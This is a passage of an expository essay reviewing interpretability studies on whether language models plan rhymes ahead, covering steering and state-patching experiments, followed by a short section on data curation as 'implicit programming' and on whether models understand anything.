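In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 openly available models. To push a model from one rhyme to another, they averaged its internal activity over many lines with each rhyme and added the difference between the averages at the end of the first line. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. To check whether the second line's earlier words also led towards the new rhyme, they deleted the first line and the final word and had the model fill in the ending again. It chose the new rhyme about as often as it recovered the original rhyme in unaltered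 poems, so the earlier words were leading towards the new rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen found less planning of this kind in Qwen-3, a family of open models. In the larger models, altering the rhyme features often changed the rhyme, but the words before it didn't make the new rhyme any more likely. The results may differ partly because Hanna and Ameisen seem to have left the first line in place, which would make the old rhyme more likely. They also found planning over a shorter distance. When the largest model they traced completed a sentence about someone who handles financial records, a feature for "accountant" helped it choose "an" instead of "a".

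Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, looked for the plan at the line break in four small models and didn't find it. In one test he replaced the network's internal state at the line break with the state from a poem that had a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he left the state alone. Jacopin presents this as a limit on where Anthropic's result applies, not as a refutation. The results of Maar and colleagues suggest one reason for the limit. All their models responded to changes at the last word of the first line, but only a few responded strongly to changes at the line break. A small model may keep the rhyme information at that last word and retrieve it later.

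### Curating data as programming

On 28 September 2025, Bupe described curating data as "implicit programming". The people who select training examples influence what a network will do, even though they don't write its rules. This influence can be large. When Zhang and colleagues trained a Qwen model on physics problems constructed with their method, its score on a separate science benchmark rose from 61% to 72%.

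But programmers usually know what procedure they have written. It is very unlikely that anyone who selected text for Claude 3.5 Haiku had its method of adding 36 and 59 in mind, and Anthropic's researchers had to run experiments to discover it. Neither the curators' influence nor the use of curve fitting settles whether a model understands anything.
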